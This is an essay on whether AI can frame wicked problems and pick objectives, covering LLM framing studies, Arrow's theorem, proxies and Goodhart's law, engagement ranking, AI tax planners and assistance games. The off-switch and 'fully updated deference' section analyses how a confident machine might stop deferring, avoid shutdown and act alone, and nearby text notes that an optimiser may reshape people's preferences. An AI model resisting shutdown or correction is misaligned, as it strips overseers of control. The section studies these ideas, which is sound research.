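*AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) criticises the idea, often used to promote AI, that AI can generate "apolitical" solutions to wicked problems. Such problems have no agreed brief, so people have to negotiate what counts as an improvement and which means are acceptable before a system can optimise anything. Rehak calls it circular reasoning to expect the system to settle these questions, because it needs the answers before it can start.

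Rehak builds up to the charge with three examples. A factory can use AI to predict when a machine will break down, because hardly anyone objects to the goal or to measuring vibrations. A school that wants its pupils to learn more also has an agreeable goal, but software that tracks their behaviour and social connections raises disputes about teaching and privacy. A government that wants AI to help it make "better" decisions has not yet defined its goal. Ending world hunger is like the last example, because someone has to decide whether the options include cancelling debts, rewriting trade treaties or giving food away, and who would pay. Rehak makes the same point about city planning. If a system calculated that a city without cars was optimal, people would immediately argue about how its designers had modelled the city, and they would be no nearer to agreement than if a politician had proposed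 it.

The objection succeeds against the claim Rehak is attacking, and it doesn't depend on his view that language models recombine words statistically without understanding. Even if a system understood perfectly, people would still not have agreed. But the argument doesn't show that AI has to stay out of formulation. Simon's machine starts without a complete objective, and so does a language model when an official asks it about hunger. Either could draft a formulation for people to amend or reject, much as civil servants do for ministers. The reasoning becomes circular only if people treat the draft as agreed because a machine wrote it.

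Rehak sees little role for AI beyond calculating example scenarios and perhaps helping with implementation. Experiments can test whether it can also write drafts worth arguing over.

### What happens when language models draft the problem

Many of the experiments fix the right answer in advance. Some come from system dynamics, a method that represents a problem as a set of feedback loops. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (2025) tests whether language models can accurately transcribe causal relationships from written English, and *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) compares models on extracting causal loop diagrams from text and discussing them. A model could score perfectly on extraction without having to decide what the problem was.

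Pei and colleagues went further and asked ChatGPT 5.2 Instant to turn a plain-language description into a working simulation. The two cases were a town that profits from activities that pollute its lake and a wind-power company bidding in an electricity market. They ran each version four times, correcting ChatGPT until its output matched a description they had fixed beforehand. With a full description of the market, the first step needed 0.8 corrections on average. With a brief one it needed 4.5, and ChatGPT's first attempts contained none of the ten constants, none of the eight deep uncertainties and no objective function. The brief version gave little basis for inferring most of these, since it left out details such as the penalty for delivering too little power.

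One correction in the brief version is more revealing than the averages. The model's output included a suggestion that some of the quantities the researchers treated as constant might change over the long term. They had the model remove it because it contradicted their description. That was fair in an experiment on consistency, but in real planning the suggestion might have been the model's most useful contribution.

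The same study suggests that a language model can supply viewpoints that the planners have missed. When the researchers named an environmental regulator as a second party to the lake problem, the model generated actions the regulator could take, such as capping emissions, removing pollution or taxing it. But the researchers had chosen the parties themselves. A regulator's typical aims are also much easier to fill in than the aims of the people around a particular lake.

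Izadbakhsh, Zarinbal and colleagues compared framings of population change more directly in *A Hybrid Methodology to Bridge Expert Insight and AI Reasoning*. Experts drew one causal diagram over three group sessions and a workshop, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, drew another. The experts' diagram emphasised policy and social context, while GPT-4o's diagram presented falling fertility as a result of globalisation and modernisation that was much the same everywhere and not directly caused by government decisions. The team considered the diagrams complementary and merged them. The model then revised the merged diagram against a collection of published sources, and a panel of specialists checked it.

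The merged diagram may well contain more than either original, but the two accounts can also conflict. If modernisation lowers fertility whatever governments do, there is much less reason to expect a policy to raise it, and a diagram with both sets of arrows does not show that conflict. The instructions to GPT-4o warned that countries risked falling into a "low-fertility and population-aging trap", so neither the experts nor the model had to determine whether low fertility was the problem.

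Izadbakhsh and colleagues did not score their diagrams, but they cite an earlier system that found only about 60% of the causal links in models made by experts. That figure is hard to judge because experts also differ from one another. *InsightFlow* (2026) used a language model to draw causal graphs from patients' accounts of their mental health, and also measured how much people's graphs varied. On one measure of similarity, the model's graphs scored 0.38 to 0.46 against the human ones, while two human annotators scored 0.37 to 0.53 against each other. The model's graphs were more densely connected, averaging 1.06 triangles of linked factors, compared with 0.40 and 0.14 for the two people. A planner given such a dense diagram has more places to intervene but still has to decide which links matter.

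The most direct test of whether LLMs help people reframe problems gave a negative result. Designers often illustrate reframing with an office whose staff complain about slow lifts. Faster lifts would be unsafe, but if the problem is that waiting is frustrating, the company can improve the waiting area instead. In *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing*, Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people with design experience to find new frames for problems of about this size, such as a growing office that can no longer agree on where to have lunch. Some worked alone, while others received frames written by GPT-4o, chatted with it freely or followed a nine-step method with its help. Fifteen of the more expert participants then rated the frames without knowing how they had been produced, and the ratings for novelty and usefulness did not differ significantly between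 the groups. The most common complaint from the people using GPT-4o was that its ideas weren't new.

The experiment dates from August 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models. Its sample was large enough to detect a medium effect but could have missed a small one. Shin and colleagues also conclude that the model widened the gap between experts and novices. Among people who used the model, experts' frames were 12.5% more novel than novices', while among those who worked alone the difference was not significant. But only 62 people worked alone, compared with 218 who used the model, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gap in the smaller group.

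Language models seem to do better at listing what might matter. INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025), a press release from the operations research association, describes a study by Jay Simon and Johannes Siebert. They compared objectives written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5, Grok-2 and other tools with those that professional analysts had developed in six published cases, rating the AI's sets on nine criteria. Most of the individual objectives were reasonable, but the sets were incomplete and repetitive. They also mixed ends with means even when the tools were told not to, as a city would if it listed "more patrols" alongside "fewer assaults". Asking for step-by-step reasoning and adding a round of expert critique and revision made the sets smaller and better organised. Ralph Keeney, who pioneered this way of setting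 objectives, thought two of the AI lists were "better than most individuals could create", though he would not have used either for a proper analysis.

Operations research also has techniques for this stage, called problem structuring methods, in which the people concerned work out together what the problem is. *Integrating problem structuring methods with formal design theory* (2024) describes one of these, the cognitive map, which records how the person with the problem understands it, including their values and objectives. Another is the rich picture, an informal drawing of a situation from several points of view. *Towards Formalising Stakeholder Context using SysML v2* (2026) notes that researchers sometimes draw the picture themselves from interviews, and may misread the context or invent it. A language model working from transcripts would run the same risk.

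Yearworth (2025), in *Machine learning processes relevant to the development of a Problem Structuring Platform*, proposes a more modest role for AI. Software would sort many documents by topic to help build preliminary causal maps, a language model would supply general knowledge about the context, and a group would work on the maps through an online system. The paper presents a plan for the platform rather than a trial, but the plan leaves a group of people to say what is wrong with the maps.

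### Whether the framings widen or converge

For engineering problems, *An Empirical Exploration of ChatGPT's Ability to Support Problem Formulation Tasks* (2025) treats large differences between repeated runs as a sign that no single answer is safe to rely on. With a wicked problem, agreement between runs is the greater risk, because planners may then mistake one framing of the problem for the only one.

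Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, measured how much language models agree about solutions to climate change. In eight families of open models, they compared the base versions, which are trained only to predict text, with the post-trained versions that people normally use. They also tested cheap, fast models from leading developers and one model specialised in climate questions. Each model answered 64 differently worded prompts 50 times. Including responses to an extra set of prompts, the researchers collected 105,600 answers and sorted them into 48 topics.

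Post-training narrowed the range, and the range was narrower still in larger models. The odds that an answer would mention renewable energy were about 45 times higher in the large post-trained models than in the small base ones. If a base model mentioned a topic in 10% of its answers, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise that to about 83%. Social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy became rarer, although the leading developers' models mentioned nuclear energy much more often.

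A smaller test on poverty and homelessness, with 51,200 answers, showed a similar narrowing. The odds of mentioning retraining rose about 11-fold and the odds of mentioning a universal basic income rose about 27-fold, while the odds of mentioning reform of landlords' practices fell by a factor of about 22. The answers converged on a few well-known proposals, not just on those close to the status quo, since a basic income would be a major change.

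The prompts probably exaggerate the effect. Peter and colleagues asked for a description, often in one sentence, of the "best" or "most promising" approach, which encourages a model to give only the approach it ranks highest. An official who asked for thirty approaches would surely get landlord reform somewhere on the list. They did tell the leading developers' models to brainstorm first, which helped a little, but they counted only the final answer. They also used base models as the comparison, so the results do not show whether a room of housing officials would have produced a wider range. Because of the cost, they did not test the strongest models.

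Even so, the result is relevant to how officials are likely to use these systems, since people in a hurry do ask for the best approach. A language model may give a planner a wider view than they would have had alone, as Keeney's remark suggests, but a hundred planners in different cities who each use one may end up with nearly the same framing. Herbert Simon described how something similar could happen inside a single machine. He wrote that a solver fits new information to the concepts it already has, which strongly favours "conserving existing problem formulations".

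Planners can counter this narrowing by asking for many framings, asking how each affected group would state the problem, or using specialised models. The climate model in the study kept more of the original range, though it too neglected alternative economic systems. Peter and colleagues needed the base models for comparison to see that landlord reform had dropped out. A city will seldom have those models, but its tenants are likely to bring up landlord reform.

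## Choosing the measure of success

Suppose a city has settled what its problem is. It wants a freeway across town, and everyone accepts that the road should be fast and should spare homes and parks. Engineers have found three possible routes. An optimising system cannot choose between the routes without an objective function that combines the three aims into one score.

The usual choice is a weighted sum. Somebody scores each route from 0 to 10 on each criterion and gives each criterion a weight *w*, so that the weights add up to 1:

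score = *w*₁ × travel time + *w*₂ × homes kept + *w*₃ × parkland kept

The weights act as exchange rates. If they are equal, a route that loses a point on parkland can make up for it by gaining a point on travel time. The rate also depends on how much a point represents. If a route loses one point for every 20 houses lost and the city changes that to every 10, homes count for twice as much even though the weights are the same.

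### Three routes and three groups

Commuters give travel time a weight of 0.5, householders give homes 0.5 and park users give parkland 0.5. Each group gives the other two criteria 0.25 each. The commuters' total for route A is 0.5 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 5 = 6.25.

| Route | Travel time | Homes kept | Parkland kept | Commuters' total | Householders' total | Park users' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
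| A | 9 | 2 | 5 | 6.25 | 4.5 | 5.25 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 3 | 5.75 | 6.25 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

Commuters rank the routes A-B-C, householders B-C-A and park users C-A-B. If the groups are the same size, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Whichever route the city builds, a majority would have preferred another. Voting on two routes at a time doesn't help, because the order of the votes decides the winner. If the first vote is between A and B, C wins the final, but if the first is between B and C, A wins.

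If the city weights the criteria equally, A scores 5.33, and B and C tie on 5.67. Small changes in the weights can make any of the three routes win. If homes and parkland split the remaining weight equally, C wins when travel time gets less than a third of the total weight, B wins when it gets between a third and 0.4, and A wins when it gets more than 0.4. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would break the tie in favour of B (144, against 135 for C and 90 for A), but the city would need a reason to multiply.

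A planner who didn't have to answer to the public would have a similar difficulty. Ranking the routes by travel time gives A-B-C, by homes B-C-A and by parkland C-A-B, which are the same three rankings. More searching might find a fourth route that does better than these on every criterion, and the city should look for one. But more searching would not settle the choice among these three, because the system has already scored them all.

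### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that the difficulty goes well beyond majority voting. He considered any rule that takes people's rankings of three or more options and returns a single ranking for the group. The group's ranking has to be complete, so that it compares every pair of options (ties are allowed), and consistent, so that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. In the form economists now usually give it, the theorem says that for a finite group of two or more people, no such rule can meet all four of these conditions:

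- The rule works whatever rankings people happen to hold.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the group always follows.

Majority voting fails because the group's ranking can be circular. A points system, with two points for each first place and one for each second, avoids circles but breaks the third condition. In the freeway example, every route gets three points. Suppose park users move A above C, making their ranking A-C-B. A then has four points and beats B, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. This matters for wicked problems because someone can always propose another option. Under a points system, a planner may be able to change which of two routes scores higher by adding a third that nobody wants to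 build.

One way around this problem is to compare welfare between people. Arrow's rule uses only rankings, so it cannot take into account that householders might suffer more from route A than commuters would gain. In the 1970s Amartya Sen and other economists showed that rules which use such comparisons can satisfy versions of the other conditions. Suppose the groups' totals in the table measure welfare on a common scale. Adding them up gives 16 for A and 17 each for B and C. If the city decides that a point matters twice as much to householders, because they might lose their homes, B wins. If it decides this about park users instead, C wins. The city could learn a lot from surveys about how people cope with losing a home or a park, but somebody would still have to decide how to put the two losses on one scale, and whether to add up welfare or put the worst-off group first.

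Another way to avoid the problem is to stop requiring the rule to work for all rankings. If people can place the options in one shared order, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting no longer produces circles. A dispute over how many lanes to build might fit this pattern. The three routes do not, because the middle option in such an order can never be anybody's last choice, and each route is last for one of the groups. A city could make the pattern fit by asking people about construction cost alone, but it would then have decided to leave homes and parks out of the vote.

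Both escapes are reasonable in some circumstances, and governments routinely use them. Each needs a value judgement that the rankings don't contain, so a system given only the rankings would have to get that judgement elsewhere.

### Leaving some options unranked

A group can also stop requiring a complete ranking. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, recommends this for AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives. He argues from population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, rather than from Arrow's theorem. He thinks Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, partly because they may be able to compare people's preferences.

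The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who later criticised the ten properties of wicked problems with Roussos, proved several theorems in this field. One begins with four conditions that most people find plausible:

- Some very happy population is at least as good as any population, however large, whose members have lives barely worth living.
- Adding people whose lives are worth living, while making everyone else better off, does not make things worse.
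- If a population has enough people at the bottom, sharing welfare equally at a level slightly above theirs does not make things worse.
- Of two equal populations of the same size, the happier one is better.

Suppose the members of the very happy population become slightly happier, and a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living join them. By the second condition, this is no worse. Sharing welfare equally at a level just above the newcomers' is no worse either, and then raising everyone's welfare a little is an improvement. The final population should therefore be better than the original. But everyone in it has a life barely worth living, so by the first condition it cannot be better.

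No complete and consistent ranking can satisfy all four conditions. Philosophers often respond by giving one of them up, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a machine while people disagree about which one to drop. He would let the system report that it cannot compare some outcomes. He proves that it must leave at least two comparisons open to escape a circle. In the freeway example, if the system ranks A above B and B above C, consistency forces it to rank A above C, so it cannot leave only that pair undecided.

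He also considers a system that gives probabilities, such as a 70% chance that one outcome is better than another. In a circle of *n* comparisons, at least one must have at least a 1/*n* chance of being wrong. For the three routes, this minimum is a third, which a city could achieve by picking one of the three groups at random and adopting its ranking.

The argument is persuasive for decisions that affect who will exist. It is weaker for freeways, where a weighted sum gives a complete and consistent ranking and the dispute is over whose weights to use. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between almost any competing aims, but his proofs apply only where people's principles actually produce circular rankings. A system that cannot rank its options could ask for supervision, choose at random or do nothing, and he admits that none of these is ideal. If it does nothing about the freeway, the householders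 and park users keep what they have and the commuters lose. Asking for supervision at least shows the city that it still has a choice to make, which a single score would have hidden.

### What a proxy leaves out

People who agree completely about their values can still choose a bad measure, because some of what they value is hard to count. They then have to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about. If a proxy for comparing the three routes omits one criterion and weights the other two equally, the route that does worst on the omitted criterion wins. Omitting parkland makes B win, which keeps the least parkland, omitting homes makes A win, which destroys the most homes, and omitting travel time makes C win, which is the slowest.

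I constructed

 these scores to make the effect plain, and real routes need not behave so neatly.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when the effect is unavoidable. In its model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, and their utility rises with each one. Each attribute has a minimum, and resources are limited, so eventually more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a machine a proxy that rises with only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is less than *L*. The machine then keeps changing the world to push the proxy towards its maximum.

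If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because as long as one is above its minimum, the machine can lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts. This may be harmless if the minimum is tolerable. The loss can become arbitrarily large under two further conditions: pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result holds regardless of how the machine searches.

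"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content online. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. A system that counts only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and nothing of the other two, a total of about 14.1. In the paper's simulation, which started with high diversity and well-being, total utility rose at first and then fell. It ended below its starting point whichever two attributes the system counted.

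Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The machine could hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain, but it is hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed. Or the person could keep updating the proxy to include whatever matters most at the time. This works if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. A recommendation system may meet the second requirement. A freeway project doesn't, because revising the measure halfway through wouldn't bring back the demolished houses. The model also includes only one person's utility, so it doesn't cover disagreement about what to add to the proxy next.

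Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. Later work examines how the law's strength depends on the distribution of a proxy's errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines the options with the highest proxy scores. If the gap between proxy and goal follows a normal distribution, huge errors are rare and the law is very weak. If huge errors are more common than hugely good options, the top scores come mainly from errors, and a higher score can go with a worse result. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points out that optimisation stays useful in the opposite case, where extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors. These results cover particular families of distributions, and a planner will seldom know which applies, since finding out would require measuring the goal itself.

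*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) finds that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy does worse than an agent with no guidance, unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the goal. But a sufficiently limited agent can improve on the present using a proxy that contains only a modest amount. This supports using simple measures for small adjustments, such as the timing of traffic lights, more than for redesigning a city.

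A proxy can also go wrong without omitting a whole value. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) distinguishes three kinds of error, using traffic as an example. A proxy may include commuting time and emissions but weight them wrongly. It may use a different quantity for the same idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time. Or it may cover too small an area, such as by counting congestion on highways but not on local streets. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) adds that even a small reward for a means can lead an optimiser to pursue the means without going on to the end. A housing agency that earned a little credit for each planning permission might score best by issuing permissions forever, even if nobody built the houses.

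### Engagement as a measure

Social media companies have optimised a proxy on a very large scale. Their ranking algorithms predict which posts a user will click on, share or reply to, and the companies treat this engagement as a sign of what the user wants. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on Twitter, now X, in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

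The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. They also made users feel worse about that side. Users wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18, but slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, by 0.06. Engagement was therefore of some use as a proxy for what users wanted, but it did badly on politics, where what one person reads may affect how they treat others.

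Ranking by what users said they wanted would have had its own drawbacks. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each user's tweets this way, which reduced anger and hostility. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The new ranking drew on only about twenty tweets per user, so a platform with a larger pool might do better. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study did not follow them over time.

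A newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap between engagement and values. It compared the values that 715 American users said they held in autumn 2024, such as tradition or caring, with the values expressed in the posts the algorithm promoted. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. For the values the algorithm amplified, the average correlation was −0.15. That correlation was clearly negative for Democrats and close to zero for Republicans.

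Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the cause. People often reply to posts they object to, and code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The audit did not test this explanation experimentally. If this explanation is right, much of the trouble comes from a weight that the company chose and could change. The company would then have to decide whether to aim for the values of the designers, the average user or each individual user, a question Epstein and colleagues leave open.

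### Taxing for equality times productivity

Income tax is a harder test, because people disagree openly about what it should achieve. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) used reinforcement learning to set tax rates in a simulated economy. Workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. At the start of each tax year, a planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue is shared equally. The workers learn to maximise their own utility, which rises with money and falls with labour, while the planner learns to maximise a measure of social welfare.

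The main measure was equality multiplied by productivity, which is the total of all incomes. Equality is 1 − *G* × *N*/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of workers and *G* is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything.

In the first version, the planner scored 16% higher on this measure than the alternatives, which included a tax based on a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. A revised version of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) reported gains over the Saez tax of about 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. The planner kept its lead even though high earners learned to shift income between years to pay less tax. But in a 2020 experiment with human participants, the learned tax achieved roughly the same trade-off between equality and productivity as the Saez tax.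 The team wrote that the results were "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy".

The researchers themselves chose to measure success by multiplying equality by total income. This treats a 10% rise in equality as worth the same as a 10% rise in total income, which many people would dispute. Suppose one tax gives equality of 0.8 and an income of 100, and another gives 0.5 and 170. The second scores higher, by 85 to 80. If equality is squared before multiplying, to give it more importance, the first scores higher, by 64 to 42.5. The measure also leaves out how hard people work, although the simulated workers take that into account.

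Zheng and colleagues also ran the planner with a second measure, which adds up the workers' utilities and gives more weight to those with low incomes. The Saez tax always scored higher on this measure than a simplified version of the US federal tax, but the federal tax often scored higher on the product measure, especially with ten workers. The planner could optimise either measure, but its success at both gave no reason to prefer one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise concludes that the ranking of tax schedules depends on the welfare function, and also on people not responding in ways the simulation leaves out.

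Two successors replaced the learned planner with a language model. *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 households over 120 months, with language models playing both the households and the government. The paper presents this as a way to avoid contentious calculations of welfare, but it still used one to judge the outcome, multiplying equality by productivity, now defined as average wealth. The language model achieved the best long-run score of the four systems compared. It also produced inflation of about 8%, higher than under the Saez tax, but the score did not include inflation.

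*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the income-weighted sum of utilities instead. The researchers gave 100 simulated workers incomes and backgrounds based on US census data, and had a small language model propose tax rates. The abstract reports an improvement on the Saez tax, but the detailed results put the Saez tax ahead in both settings. In the main setting, welfare was 93% higher under the language model's tax than under the US federal rates, and 114% higher under the Saez tax. The researchers found that Saez tax by adjusting the language model's solution.

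Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner, which takes some of the choice away from the researchers. In a society of three workers, two kept electing each other, and the third got about 25% less utility. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare sometimes rose above what the fixed tax had achieved. But the researchers still had to use the measure of welfare they had chosen at the start to call that an improvement.

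## Learning the objective from people

Researchers had to write down a measure of welfare before any of these tax planners could start. Other AI researchers try to remove that step by having the machine learn the goal from what people do, choose or vote for. If this worked for a wicked problem, a city could delegate the choice of measure along with the search for a solution, and the lack of a written goal would no longer be an objection to optimisation.

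### A machine that is unsure of its goal

In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) represents what the machine doesn't know as a parameter, θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible value of θ, revises these probabilities as it watches the person, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

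In the paper's example, a person needs paperclips and staples. The person makes two items, and then the machine makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. At first the machine treats every value of θ as equally likely, so θ averages 1/2. Ninety of either item would be worth 45 on average, while 50 of each is worth 50 whatever θ is, so the machine would make 50 of each. Then the person makes two staples. Suppose people do this only if θ is below 1/3, and the machine can use that fact. The remaining values of θ average 1/6, so a staple is worth 5/6 on average. Ninety staples are now worth 75 on average, so the machine makes those instead.

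The person also has a reason to teach the machine. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1, so someone working alone would make two staples. But the machine would then make 90 more staples, worth 45.9 to this person. If the person made one of each, the machine would make the mixture, worth 50. The person therefore does better by giving up 0.02 to send a clearer signal.

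Learning the objective from people improves on a fixed proxy because people can often show what they want without being able to write a formula for it. Researchers are also extending the method beyond toy problems. Earlier experiments used around ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10^400.

### Why it asks, and when it stops asking

Uncertainty about the goal also gives the machine a reason to let people overrule it. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, explains this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An AI assistant is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. As far as it knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice agrees, and the booking is then worth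 30 on average. If she refuses, nothing happens, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves more generally that if a machine is unsure whether its plan is good or bad for a person, and the person vetoes exactly the bad plans, then proposing the plan and waiting is better than acting or doing nothing. But the advantage shrinks towards zero as the machine becomes more certain. For example, if the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90, asking first is worth 40.5 on average, and booking without asking is worth 40.

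Asking has so small an advantage here that a little human error is enough to make the assistant stop deferring. Neth calculates that if Alice's answer misrepresents what she wants more than about 1.2% of the time, the confident assistant does better by booking without asking. The less certain assistant in the first example would keep asking until her error rate passed about 31%. Ignoring people can be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should not let a toddler switch it off. But when residents reject a freeway plan, a machine has to distinguish a mistake on their part from a preference it has not accounted for. In a wicked problem, the planners and the residents may disagree about which of the two it is.

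Designers could keep the machine unsure on purpose, but in simulations Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine with more doubt than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of options. The theorem also assumes that the machine maximises expected utility. Neth notes that a machine that gives extra weight to the worst case may rationally avoid information because it might be misleading. Planners facing deep uncertainty often want cautious rules of this kind, so they can't assume that a machine following them will defer.

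Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, describes a further difficulty. A machine that expects to learn nearly everything about people's values by observing them may do better by its own standards if it avoids being shut down, finishes learning and then acts alone. If some doubts remain that no evidence can settle, it will average over them and behave as if it had a fixed goal. This is dangerous only if the machine has learned the wrong values, and according to the article, starting probabilities that reliably led it to the right ones would solve most of the problem.

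### Values the machine has not considered

A machine can learn only goals that its designers included among the possibilities. Suppose a machine planning the freeway has two hypotheses, that the city cares mainly about travel time or mainly about homes, and gives each a probability of 50%. Its model predicts that people will choose route A over route B 90% of the time under the first hypothesis and 10% under the second. Two park users now choose A over B because A spares more parkland. The first choice raises the probability that the city cares mainly about travel time to 90%, and the second raises it to about 99%. The machine then recommends A, which destroys the most homes and isn't the park users' favourite either, and with the probability so high it has little reason to consult anyone else.

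Adding parkland to the hypotheses would fix this example. A set of 10^400 goals is much less likely to leave out a relevant goal than a set of two, but it may still omit the consideration that residents will raise at next month's meeting. If people can always reformulate a wicked problem, they can always bring up a value that the designers left out.

The basic assistance game also has only one person. If a machine treats a city as one person, it will interpret a disagreement between commuters and householders as noise, or as uncertainty about a value they share. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the game to several people. Impossibility results such as Arrow's theorem then apply, and people may gain by misleading the machine about what they want. In one version, people first show their preferences by choosing among options with different payoffs.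 A misleading choice lowers their own payoff, so they have less reason to mislead. But the researchers still decide how to weigh one person against another, because they have the machine maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs.

Observing people's choices more closely may not supply those weights. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, show how a machine could learn someone's taste in risotto from comparisons between recipes with different amounts of butter. However many comparisons it sees, it learns only how the person ranks the recipes, which doesn't determine how much more they enjoy one than another. Likewise, a machine could learn perfectly that householders prefer B and commuters prefer A without learning which group would lose more.

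Assistance games usually also assume that the person knows the goal from the start. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes this, and also that the person knows the machine's starting probabilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people instead construct preferences from their values and reasons, often when they have to choose. Sometimes they can't rank two options. A person deciding whether to leave a poor democracy for a rich country without political freedom may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them.

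People's preferences also change, sometimes because of the policy itself. After the city builds a freeway, some residents leave and others move to the suburbs because they can now commute. A machine that surveyed the area ten years later would find the road more popular, but that wouldn't show that the original residents had been wrong to oppose it. A machine that optimises for future approval may even have an incentive to make people easier to satisfy. It could instead optimise for what people would want if they were better informed, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this doesn't help when the old and new preferences are equally well informed. In that case, someone has to decide which preferences to count.

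Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think learning from preferences works for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip, in which people readily trade time against comfort. They object to treating those choices as a complete account of what someone values.

### San Francisco's ranked lists

In 2011, San Francisco's school district began assigning school places according to families' stated preferences. It used a matching algorithm rather than machine learning, but the objective still came from people. Families ranked as many schools as they liked, and the algorithm satisfied their rankings as efficiently as school capacity and priority rules allowed. In theory, no family could gain by misreporting its preferences. The district hoped to reduce racial isolation, give children fair access to opportunities and make the process transparent. In December 2018, its board voted to replace the system after finding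 that segregation had increased and many parents were unhappy.

Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, looked for the reasons in interviews with 13 parents, 12 online discussions and the applications of 4,594 children who were due to start kindergarten in 2017. Judged by its own objective, the algorithm served disadvantaged children very well. Children from areas with the lowest test scores had priority, and 96% of them got their first choice, compared with 58% of other children. But the children with priority enrolled in schools where, on average, 45% of third graders met the state's standard in English, compared with 57% in other children's schools. Priority did help some children, since the average for schools in their neighbourhoods was only 32%.

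A family's first choice was often the best school it could reach, or the best it had heard of. One parent without a car ruled out a school because getting there meant taking a kindergartner with special needs three blocks uphill. Another compared touring schools to a full-time job. Many relied on other parents, whose opinions sometimes reflected stereotypes about race and class. Families with priority ranked 5.5 schools on average, compared with 11.6 for other families. Those with priority may have had less time for research, or may just have expected to get a school near the top of their list.

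A more capable system could have corrected for some of this. With data on which families lacked a car, it might have inferred that they ranked a distant school low because of the journey, and the district could have sent a bus. But Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, note that the schools would have stayed heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice. The district wanted integration as well as satisfied families, and it couldn't learn from the families' lists how much of one to give up for the other. A council of African American parents also wanted better programmes in low-resource neighbourhoods, but families could rank only programmes that already existed.

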